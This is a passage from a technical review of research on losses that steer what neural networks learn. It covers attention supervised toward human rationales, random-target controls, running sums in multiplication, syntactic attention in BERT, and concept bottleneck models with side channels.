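| Constraint on top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Constraint on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

Strengthening the constraint on the top layer improved that layer's score but left both versions of DecompX slightly below where they had started. Constraining rollout raised the scores of every method, including several that the training did not target. Rollout leaves out the length of the value vectors and all of the MLP blocks, so a network could in principle satisfy this constraint superficially too. But ALTI includes the value vectors, DecompX includes both the value vectors and the MLP blocks, and their scores rose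 by 18 to 29 points.

The constraint lowered F1 on the SST-2 test set from 94.4 to 91.1. It also lowered F1 on all four outside datasets, for instance from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon reviews. As λ increased in steps to 100, the task loss rose as the rationale loss fell, and it rose faster for rollout than for top-layer attention. The obvious interpretation is that unmarked words also carry evidence about the label, so a model that may not use them has less to go on. The models that best matched the rationales were not the most robust ones, which undercuts the usual motive for the method. These results come from one pretrained model and one task, with short sentences in which nearly half the words belong to the rationale.

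### Random words as targets

Supervising attention improves performance in some settings, but the gains are inconsistent. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) supervised attention in the last layer of four small transformers on 14 classification tasks. Averaged over three runs, F1 improved on 6 tasks for BERT, 8 for ModernBERT, 7 for Pythia and 6 for GPT-Neo. The largest gain was 14%, for BERT recognizing arguments on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo, which process text only from left to right, did not benefit on either version of that task.

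Such an improvement may not come from the rationales themselves, so Herrewijnen and colleagues added a control that earlier work on text had left out. For each training text, they picked as many random tokens as the annotator had marked, avoiding the marked ones where possible, and trained attention toward the random tokens instead. When the rationale covered more than half of a sentence's tokens, the control target was every token outside it.

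Random targets often worked as well as human rationales. With 200 training sentences from SST and the attention-mass loss, BERT reached an F1 (here from 0 to 1) of 0.86 with human rationales and 0.89 with random tokens. Without any attention loss it scored 0.37, but it had scored 0.55 with only 100 sentences, so the 200-sentence run probably failed to train properly and the size of the gain means little. The similar scores for human and random targets are more informative. On 500 of the long film reviews, which target did better depended on the distance measure. Human rationales scored 0.81 with absolute error and 0.92 with squared error, and random tokens scored 0.92 and 0.80.

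Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that training attention toward irrelevant words helps because the extra loss acts as noise, which makes it harder for the model to memorize its training set. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that the model could fit them only by memorizing. BERT without an attention loss started to overfit after about 100 training steps, and DeBERTa, a newer relative, after about 70. With an attention loss, neither model fit the shuffled labels, and the curves for human and random targets looked much the same. A loss that only spread attention evenly over the text performed about as well as no attention loss, so the benefit seems to require a target that differs between words.

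They also checked what the models relied on, using SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution by leaving out many different combinations of tokens. For BERT trained on all of SST with the KL loss, agreement between attention and the rationales rose from an AUC of 0.49 to 0.83, while agreement between SHAP scores and the rationales went from 0.64 to 0.61. This matches the result of Ferreira and colleagues, who used a different model and attribution method.

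### Where human rationales did better

The same paper reports an exception, in a test where the model could use a shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and edited the punctuation in some of them. In the edited positive reviews, every full stop and question mark became an exclamation mark; in the edited negative reviews, every full stop and exclamation mark became a question mark. A model can then label the edited reviews perfectly from the punctuation alone. The researchers tested the model on unedited reviews and on reviews with the punctuation flipped, where a model that follows the shortcut gets the answer wrong.

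These are the F1 scores for BERT with the squared-error loss, averaged over three seeds:

| Training reviews with the shortcut | Test reviews | No attention loss | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 25% | Unedited | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Unedited | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
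| 75% | Unedited | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The random targets never included exclamation or question marks, so they also drew attention away from the shortcut, but they helped very little. Directing attention to words that reveal the sentiment evidently mattered, and a noise effect cannot easily explain that.

The improvement on flipped reviews is modest. Tossing a coin would give an F1 of about 0.5, so a model that scores 0.27 still follows the punctuation most of the time. The last row of the table is more impressive, because when three quarters of the training reviews contained the shortcut, the model with human rationales still learned to judge ordinary reviews, and the others mostly did not. Human rationales also beat random tokens with absolute error (0.78 against 0.43) and KL divergence (0.82 against 0.62), but with order loss the random tokens did equally well.

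DeBERTa relied less on the shortcut to begin with. With absolute error and 25% of reviews edited, human rationales raised its flipped score from 0.51 to 0.73, while random tokens raised it only to 0.52. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.24 or more, so this evidence is weaker than it appears from the means. Larger values of λ increased the benefit of human rationales, at least when half the reviews contained the shortcut.

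The result is compatible with a mostly superficial effect on ordinary reviews. These reviews contain many overlapping clues to the sentiment, and a model trained without human rationales already uses many of them, so adding rationales corrects little.

### The same argument about images

Researchers on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about a picture, had encountered the random-target problem years earlier. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that penalize a model when its answer is more sensitive to unimportant regions of the picture than to those people consider important. HINT compares whole rankings of regions, and SCR compares important regions with unimportant ones. Both methods act on gradients rather than attention weights.

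The benchmark was VQA-CPv2, in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly on the test. Accuracy rose from 40.1% for the baseline to 48.2% with HINT and 49.1% with SCR. Shrestha and colleagues then inverted the importance scores, so that training favoured the irrelevant regions, and got 48.0% with HINT and 49.2% with SCR. When they used new random scores in every pass through the data, they got 48.1% and 49.2%.

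Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9% in all of these versions, which explains the result. The extra loss interfered with the learned habit of guessing from the question, a habit that lowers accuracy on this benchmark. To confirm this, the researchers dropped the importance scores and added a loss that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy. On a version of the dataset where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

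Human guidance had some effect on the gradients, since the versions with human scores had the best match between sensitive and relevant regions. The match was still poor. The most sensitive region was among the three most relevant ones for only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's.

Two later papers argue that the idea deserved a better test. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the data are at fault. In one large dataset, the common method of matching objects to the relevant part of a picture by location labels an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning labels 2.6. Some questions also concern things missing from the model's input features. Cues this noisy are bound to make human guidance look more like random guidance.

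The other reply, *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), changed the method by adding four training objectives to the task loss. The model has to answer correctly when it sees only the relevant objects (sufficiency) and give an uncertain answer when it sees only the irrelevant ones (uncertainty). Its answer should not be very sensitive to irrelevant objects (invariance), and its sensitivities as a whole should resemble the human importance scores (alignment). Ying, Hase and Bansal also tried supervising attention weights, but dropped this after early experiments suggested it was ineffective.

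On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact records of which objects matter, training with human annotations raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% when the usual answers shifted. Random annotations lowered it to 33.3%, so the content of the annotations mattered here. This control is harsh, though, because hiding random objects while keeping the label often removes what the question is about. A fairer comparison is a model trained on random subsets of the objects as well as the full scenes, with no pressure on its gradients. It scored 39.1%, so the human annotations added 4.7 points. With a stronger pretrained model, the gain over the baseline was about one point.

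Ying and colleagues also found that agreement with human explanations goes along with correct predictions only when the model's explanations are faithful. They sorted about four million predictions by faithfulness, judged by whether keeping or removing the objects the explanation ranked highest changed the model's confidence as expected. Among the most faithful explanations, predictions were right about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed fully with the human one, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it suggests that raising agreement alone achieves so little because a loss can raise it for faithful and unfaithful explanations alike.

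In the newest study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained separate models with each of the four objectives. For the training images, they placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that matched the label in up to 95% of them. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then tested the models on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

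The invariance and alignment objectives, which act on the model's gradients, increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. They improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which shows the model the clothing alone during training, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the attributions much less. The researchers chose λ for each objective by its accuracy on the same test conditions, so all the accuracy gains are biased upward.

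Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance directly by showing the trained models images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. Sufficiency most reliably increased the models' reliance on the clothing, especially when the shortcut was a square or a background. It worked less well for the tint, which remains on the clothing when the background is removed. The improvements in attribution carried over well to related gradient methods but weakly to SHAP and other methods that alter the input.

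### Could attribution methods miss a real change?

The case against supervised attention relies on attribution methods, which are imperfect. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this may affect their own results. In the punctuation test with 25% edited reviews, human rationales changed BERT's behavior, but SHAP's agreement with the rationales was 0.58, compared with 0.59 without an attention loss. With 75% edited reviews, F1 on ordinary reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83, but SHAP agreement rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

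The summary score may be part of the problem. An average review has about 456 unmarked tokens, of which perhaps 25 end a sentence. If all 25 went from ranking above every marked word to ranking below every marked word, the AUC would rise by 25/456, or about 0.055. A model could therefore stop using the punctuation entirely and the AUC would barely change. Measuring the SHAP scores of the punctuation marks directly would be a much more sensitive test.

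Dembinsky and colleagues also found a mismatch. With the strongest background shortcut, sufficiency improved both accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but the fidelity score fell for all six attribution methods they tried. That score tests whether changing the highest-ranked parts of an image affects the output most. *Learning to Explain* (2026) points out two problems with tests that delete parts of the input. Deleting words creates texts unlike any the model has seen, and other pathways in the network can make up for the missing words. The paper favors judging explanations by their agreement with human rationales. That may suit someone who wants readable explanations, but it cannot reveal a bypass, because a rationale loss trains the model to produce that agreement.

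The objection weakens the SHAP results more than those of Ferreira and colleagues. Their attribution methods responded when the constraint on rollout forced a large change, with DecompX rising from 57.5 to 81.3. DecompX moved by less than one point when they supervised or constrained the top layer. It could have missed a small change, but a shift toward the marked words close in size to the change in attention should have been visible. They also confirmed that removing the tokens ranked highest by DecompX and ALTI affected the model's predictions more than removing those ranked highest by the other methods. They tested this only on models without a rationale loss, so it is less certain that the two methods remain as faithful after supervision.

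Testing a model with a shortcut flipped or shown alone avoids much of this uncertainty, because what the model uses then visibly affects its answer. In these tests, training BERT's attention to match human rationales made the model rely somewhat less on punctuation, but it still misclassified most reviews in which the shortcut was flipped.

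## Structure losses that changed what the model learned

Training a classifier to attend to marked words mostly did not change how much it relied on them. Other researchers supervised things that were harder for a network to do without, and some of their losses had much larger effects.

### Running sums in multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, supervised the running sum that people compute for each column of a long multiplication. Write the digits of the two numbers as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the right. The running sum for column k is

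ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1)

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 86, the columns are:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7·6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7·8 + 4·6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4·8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

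Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 4042. The dependencies grow quickly with longer numbers. When both numbers have four digits, column 3 adds four products, and the carry into it depends on six more.

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of four heads on four-digit problems. With the ordinary next-token loss, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It learned the digits at both ends but never the middle ones, and a 12-layer model did no better. The researchers then attached a linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer and trained the readouts to output ĉₖ at the position where the model predicts digit k. The structure loss was the mean squared error of these readouts. With this loss, the two-layer model got 99% of whole answers right.

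They looked for the mechanism in the attention maps. In the first layer, heads attended to pairs of digits, one from each number, which would allow the model to store partial products at various positions for the second layer to retrieve. One second-layer head also attended to all the digits needed for the current column at once. Bai and colleagues had found a similar tree-shaped attention pattern in another successful model, which they trained on written-out working that they gradually removed. They tested that model more thoroughly, by swapping single digits of the input and probing for the running sum.

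The jump from 1% to 99% is strong evidence that the loss changed what the network learned, but it doesn't show that the answers pass through the two supervised heads. The first layer has to gather the right products for the readout to be correct, and the second layer's other two heads could then use those products too. Ablating the supervised heads would test this, but Bai and colleagues did not report doing so.

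There are also remedies besides the loss. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single row. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

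### Attention between grammatically linked words

BERT learns by predicting words that have been masked out of a text. During ordinary training, some of its heads come to attend to a word's grammatical partners, for instance from a noun to its adjective. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether BERT needs this pattern by rewarding or penalizing it during training. They scored each pair of linked words by

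γ(i, j) = max α(i→j) + max α(j→i)

where α is the attention weight and each maximum runs over all heads and layers. The loss was

L = L_task + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

with the sum over all linked pairs in the text. Suppose the strongest head gives a weight of 0.6 from "ugly" to "nests" and the strongest in the other direction gives 0.3. Then γ is 0.9, and with λ = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for suppression, the pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. A negative λ rewards the pattern instead.

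They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". A model scores a point when it finds the correct sentence more probable, so guessing gives 0.5. GLUE is an average over language tasks after further training on each. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs:

| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
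|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression lowered the grammar score, and a general decline in quality probably isn't the whole explanation, since the model with rewarded attention had a much worse loss and kept its grammar score. But rewarding the pattern did not improve grammar, and the formula may be one reason. Penalizing the largest weight reduces every head's direct attention between the two words, whereas rewarding it requires only one head to attend to the linked word, and later layers need not use what that head collects.

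In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, well after step 10,000, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. When a penalty suppressed this attention, the loss began a different drop at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that uses the meaning of distant words. The suppressed model first improved at predicting words from long contexts and only later from shorter ones, and its attention depended less on the distance between words.

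Lifting the penalty at step 3,000 made syntactic attention appear earlier and more strongly than usual. It also improved quality slightly, but the gain was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the penalty while the model was switching to the alternative strategy produced the worst models. After much longer suppression, syntactic attention never rose suddenly.

Chen and colleagues intervened on training, so their comparison is causal evidence that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, helps BERT learn grammar. The penalty may also have reduced useful attention to nearby words in general, because syntactically linked words are often neighbours. The comparison doesn't test whether a finished model uses its syntactic attention heads on a given sentence. Chen and colleagues distrust ablation as a test of this, since a network may fail without a component only because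 other parts have become entangled with it. Observation alone would also have been misleading, because the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammar scores across 25 ordinary BERT models.

### The words that decide a pronoun

Translating "it" into French means choosing "il" or "elle", depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. In "Have we got her report? Yes, it's in the infirmary", the translation is "il" because "rapport" is masculine. Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, asked 20 professional translators to choose between two translations and highlight the words that helped them decide. The researchers then added a KL divergence loss that pulled the ambiguous pronoun's attention toward the highlighted words. They applied this loss to one model from the start of training and to another after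 it had learned to translate.

On 200 handwritten pronoun examples, accuracy rose from 60.0% without guidance to 69.0% with guidance from the start and 62.5% with later guidance. On a larger set it was 90.0%, 91.1% and 90.6%. These gains alone could be another side effect of adding a loss, like those from random targets in classifiers. Yin and colleagues did not train on random targets, but they did hide parts of the context from the finished models and again ask for the better of two translations:

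| Hidden from the model | Accuracy without guidance | Guided from the start | Guided after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Highlighted words | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Random 10% of context words | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| All context | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

Hiding the highlighted words lowered the unguided model's score by 7.4 points, about as much as hiding random words. It lowered the guided models' scores by 15.0 and 31.7 points. Guidance therefore made the models rely more on the words that translators use. The model guided after pretraining did worse without the highlighted words than without any context, possibly because its attention then fell on the wrong noun.

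This test is causal, but it intervenes on the input, so it doesn't show whether the information travels through the guided heads. The paper is inconsistent about which attention it guided in the pretrained model. The reported scores match the version that guided only the top layer of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the translation. Ferreira and colleagues found that guiding the top layer of a sentiment classifier had almost no effect on what the classifier used. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a pronoun's gender usually depends on a few words.

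### What the successful cases might share

One hypothesis is that a structure loss changes the computation when it targets an intermediate result that the task requires, the network has no easier way to reach the answer, and the loss is applied while the mechanism is still forming. None of the three papers was designed to test this.

Evidence for the timing condition is the most mixed. Chen and colleagues found that a few thousand training steps could determine whether syntactic attention developed. But Yin and colleagues got the larger change in reliance from a model that could already translate. Their result may still fit the hypothesis. Their unguided model hardly used the highlighted words, so perhaps the mechanism for finding the right noun had not yet formed.

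The other two conditions have been tested more directly. Some models that answer questions about pictures first generate a few vectors, called latent tokens, as a kind of visual reasoning. A loss trains these tokens to match the encoding of a helpful image, usually a crop of the original picture. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced the latent tokens of four such models with zeros, noise or other uninformative content. For every model and benchmark in the main test, at least one replacement kept accuracy within two points of the original. A crop contains only information that is already in the picture, so the models could answer without using the latent tokens.

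Viveiros and colleagues then retrained one of the models on pictures with the relevant region masked. It scored 75% with the correct latent tokens and 59–61% with uninformative ones, while a version trained on unmasked pictures scored 78–80% with either. This is good causal evidence that whether a model uses what the loss supervises depends partly on what else it could use, though here the only alternative was to guess.

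In a more realistic test, the latent tokens were supervised to show how a Tetris-like shape looks when rotated. The model learned to use correct tokens but not to produce them. It scored 86% when given correct tokens and 25–30% when given uninformative ones, where chance is 25%. With tokens it generated itself, it scored 33%, about the same as a model trained with meaningless placeholders.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for getting language models to reason in latent steps instead of words. When the researchers removed all the latent steps on ProsQA, a set of logic problems with two possible answers each, accuracy hardly changed for three of the methods. It fell to about chance for the fourth, CoLaR, which trains each step to match a compressed encoding of the written reasoning. On school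 mathematics problems, which offer fewer shortcuts, all four methods did better with more steps.

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. But SIM-CoT, one of the three unaffected methods, also supervises every step, by requiring that a decoder can recover the written reasoning from each step. The three unaffected methods keep their accuracy without the steps, so they don't need them. CoLaR's collapse is less conclusive, because the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar input.

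### Needed results that the model did not use

Some failures seem to meet all the conditions. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) trained small transformers to work out where the holes will be after someone folds and punches a sheet of paper. Extra losses trained readouts to output the exact state of the sheet after each fold. Training used up to four folds, and the test used five to eight.

Most of the improvement over the baseline's 2.1% accuracy on the longer problems came from a different way of encoding positions. The losses raised accuracy from 65.1% to 66.7%. In a larger model with a shorter training schedule, they raised it by 8.2 points, and the gain appeared in all five runs. Gokul and Meher also trained controls on random, shuffled or scrambled states, and these did worse than the full method. But the controls lacked the better position encoding, and without it, training on the true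 states worked no better than training on false ones.

They then tested whether the model uses the state of the sheet to produce its answers. A probe read the state from eight directions in the final layer, and removing those directions did not change accuracy. Removing eight random directions lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and removing the eight with the most variance lowered it by 15.0. They also edited the activations toward the state of a different folding problem, but none of 200 edits produced that problem's answer. The model may have used the state before the final layer, and the editing method may be at fault, since the edits failed equally in a model trained without the extra losses. Still, the only evidence that the supervised states contribute to the answers is a modest rise in accuracy.

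A designer can also be wrong about which intermediate results a task needs. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes three transformers, trained only on final answers, that solved every test problem. In the one examined, the best linear probe recovered the planned intermediate value only 23.8% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. The network might have encoded the value in a form that a linear probe can't detect, but its perfect accuracy didn't guarantee that it used the planned steps.

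In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked it where Russ's spouse was born, which requires identifying Hay first, and didn't let it write out its reasoning. Their structure loss trained the output of layer 10 of 32 to encode "Hay" at the point where the question describes the spouse.

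The structure loss reached zero on the training questions, but on new questions both the loss and accuracy stayed near chance. The network apparently memorized the right name for each training question instead of learning to look it up. Even a successful lookup might not have been enough, because the loss rewards the model for producing "Hay", but later layers must also use "Hay" to find a birthplace. In Bai and colleagues' multiplication task, by contrast, getting the digit from the running sum takes only one more simple step.

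*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this diagnosis. In small transformers, copying activations between runs showed that the intermediate entity was not connecting the two facts. Adding training examples in which the model repeats the entity restored the model's ability to combine the facts. Balesni and colleagues instead suggest a loss that also rewards the model when the encoded name affects the answer. They point out that this loss would need second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training is spread over many machines.

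## Layers of named concepts and the channels around them

Training a layer to encode "Hay" achieves nothing if later layers don't use that encoding. A concept bottleneck prevents this by making the network predict a set of named concepts and passing only those predictions to the part that produces the answer. Other information can still reach that part, either within the concept scores or through an extra path that designers add to recover accuracy.

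### From input to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and adapted it to modern networks. One function, g, maps an input x to scores for k concepts. A second function, f, maps those scores to a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). To build such a model, you resize one layer of an ordinary network to k units and train on examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. The joint version minimizes the sum, over all examples, of

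L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where y is the right answer and cⱼ the true value of concept j. The first term is the task loss and the second the structure loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also trained an independent version, in which f learns from the true concepts and never sees g's predictions until testing.

One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. On a scale from 0 to 3, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. The other was to identify 200 species of birds using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The joint model got 19.9% of the photographs wrong, the independent model 24.0% and the standard network 17.5%.

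In return for any lost accuracy, users can intervene on a concept. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite the bone spur score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true concept values, and correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They contrast this with a network that predicts the concepts and the label as separate outputs of shared layers, where overwriting a concept cannot change the label. Many structure losses use separate readouts of this kind, including the one for running sums in multiplication.

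Correcting the scores in a bottleneck does not always help. When Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing its ten predicted scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The model still computed its grade entirely from those scores, but they no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

The bottleneck also doesn't determine how g arrives at the concepts. In the bird data, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A network could therefore recognize the species first and then fill in its attributes, so the label would depend on attributes that only restate an earlier answer. Concept training seemed to affect the earlier layers somewhat. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background and switched the backgrounds for testing, the standard network got 62.7% wrong and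 the joint model 48.2%.

### Extra information in the scores

A concept is either present or absent, but a model's score for it can be any number between 0 and 1, so the score can carry other information. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes inter-concept leakage, where a concept's score gives more information about another concept than its true value would, from task leakage, where the score gives more information about the answer than the true value would.

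Suppose the concepts identify an item of clothing as a top but don't distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The score for "shoes" should be near zero for all three. If it is 0.01 for T-shirts, 0.10 for pullovers and 0.20 for shirts, rounding still gives the right value every time, but f can use the differences to distinguish the garments. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the average concept loss on that score rises from 0.010 to 0.113. The task loss can fall by as much as ln 3, or 1.10, which is the loss from guessing among three equally likely garments. These scores can therefore reduce the total loss for any λ below about 10. A narrower spread of scores would add even less concept loss, though f would need larger weights to make use of it.

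In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottlenecks on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using eight concepts that do not separate all ten classes. A linear classifier given the true concepts got 60% right. An ordinary concept bottleneck got 91.2%, close to the 92.7% of an unrestricted network. As the researchers replaced the bottleneck's concept scores with the correct values, accuracy fell to the 60% level because the corrections erased the extra information the scores had carried.

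Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 leaves little room for leakage, and two models that pass on only 0s and 1s had accuracies of 52.3% and 57.7%. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead kept the soft scores but connected each class only to the concepts relevant to it. For example, the "T-shirt" output receives the score for tops but not the one for shoes. Their model had an accuracy of 57.1% and showed no sign of leakage.

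### Measuring a side channel

Preventing leakage lowers accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete, as most are. Many designers therefore add a side channel, an unlabelled path that bypasses the concepts. The predictor becomes f(c, z), where c is the concepts and z is the side channel, which the network computes directly from the input. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that this prevents clean interventions, because z may contain its own version of the concept a user is correcting.

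In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose a way to measure reliance on z. They round the concept scores and stop the task loss from changing the concept predictor, which prevents leakage through the scores. They then run each model in two modes. In default mode, z comes from the input. In bottleneck mode, they replace z with a constant, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same label.

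If the labels agree on 600 of 1,000 test items, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this example, which is too narrow. They cite Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that the measured score is off by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²)

for n test items. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000), or about 0.043. The interval is therefore 55.7% to 64.3%, and a margin of two points would take about 4,600 items.

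On a yes-or-no question, a score of 60% is also close to chance, since two unrelated predictors that each answer yes half the time agree on 50% of inputs. The score can also miss partial reliance because it compares only final labels. For example, the earlier two-channel model with a = b = 0.5 would score 100%, since removing the free channel halves the model's output without changing the sign.

The penalty that Debot and Marra build on this idea is stricter, because it compares probabilities:

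L = L_task + α · L_concept + β · D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction)

D is a distance between the two sets of probabilities, and β sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for independence from the side channel. During this training, the model also learns the constant that replaces z.

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. In one, the models predicted whether a face in CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, was male, young or attractive. The concepts were attributes such as blond hair, which do not contain enough information to make these predictions. In the other task, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores on both tasks. Even models with a flexible predictor relied on the side channel for addition, although the digits determine the sum. With the penalty,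 the flexible models could still add accurately while hardly using the side channel.

Part of the contrast may come from the test. For most of the models trained without the penalty, Debot and Marra used the average z in bottleneck mode. The predictor may never have encountered that value, so some of the labels could have changed because the input was unfamiliar. The penalty is still useful because it produces a model that works with the side channel switched off, and it can do so with little loss of accuracy. For a linear predictor on CelebA, the best accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. In the penalized model, the largest weights for "young" belonged to recognizable concepts such as gray hair, whereas many of the other model's largest weights belonged to unnamed units.

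### When the concepts suffice but the predictor does not

A model may need its side channel even when the concepts contain everything relevant. Debot and Marra illustrate this with exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose a linear predictor answers yes when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive. To get all four cases right, it needs

b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

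Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights satisfy both, so a linear predictor can get at most three of the four cases right.

Two units in a side channel solve the problem:

| c₁ | c₂ | Right answer | z₁: first concept only | z₂: second concept only | z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
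| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor now only needs to check whether z₁ + z₂ exceeds 0.5, and it can give both named concepts a weight of zero. If the four cases are equally common, each unit averages 0.25. In bottleneck mode the sum is then 0.5 for every input, so the model always gives the same answer and agrees with its default mode half the time. A strong penalty would force the model back to a linear rule on the concepts, which is at most 75% accurate.

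Adding digits leads to the same contradiction. A linear output for "the sum is 9" has to be positive for 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 but negative for 4 + 4 and 5 + 5. Debot and Marra's linear models were therefore either very accurate but wholly reliant on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A predictor made of logical rules, most of them taken from a decision tree, achieved both near-perfect accuracy and independence. Choosing a linear predictor because it is easy to read may therefore push the computation into the side channel, whose units nobody can interpret.

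### Limiting what the side channel does

An older remedy is to disentangle the side channel from the concepts, so it cannot carry a second copy of them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods. The first penalizes covariance between concept units and side-channel units. The second, whitening, rescales the units so that they are uncorrelated. The third minimizes an estimate of mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent.

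They tested each model with correct concepts, with concepts copied from a random other image, and with a randomized side channel. On the bird photographs, accuracy was:

| Model | Unchanged | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Unrestricted side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
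| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

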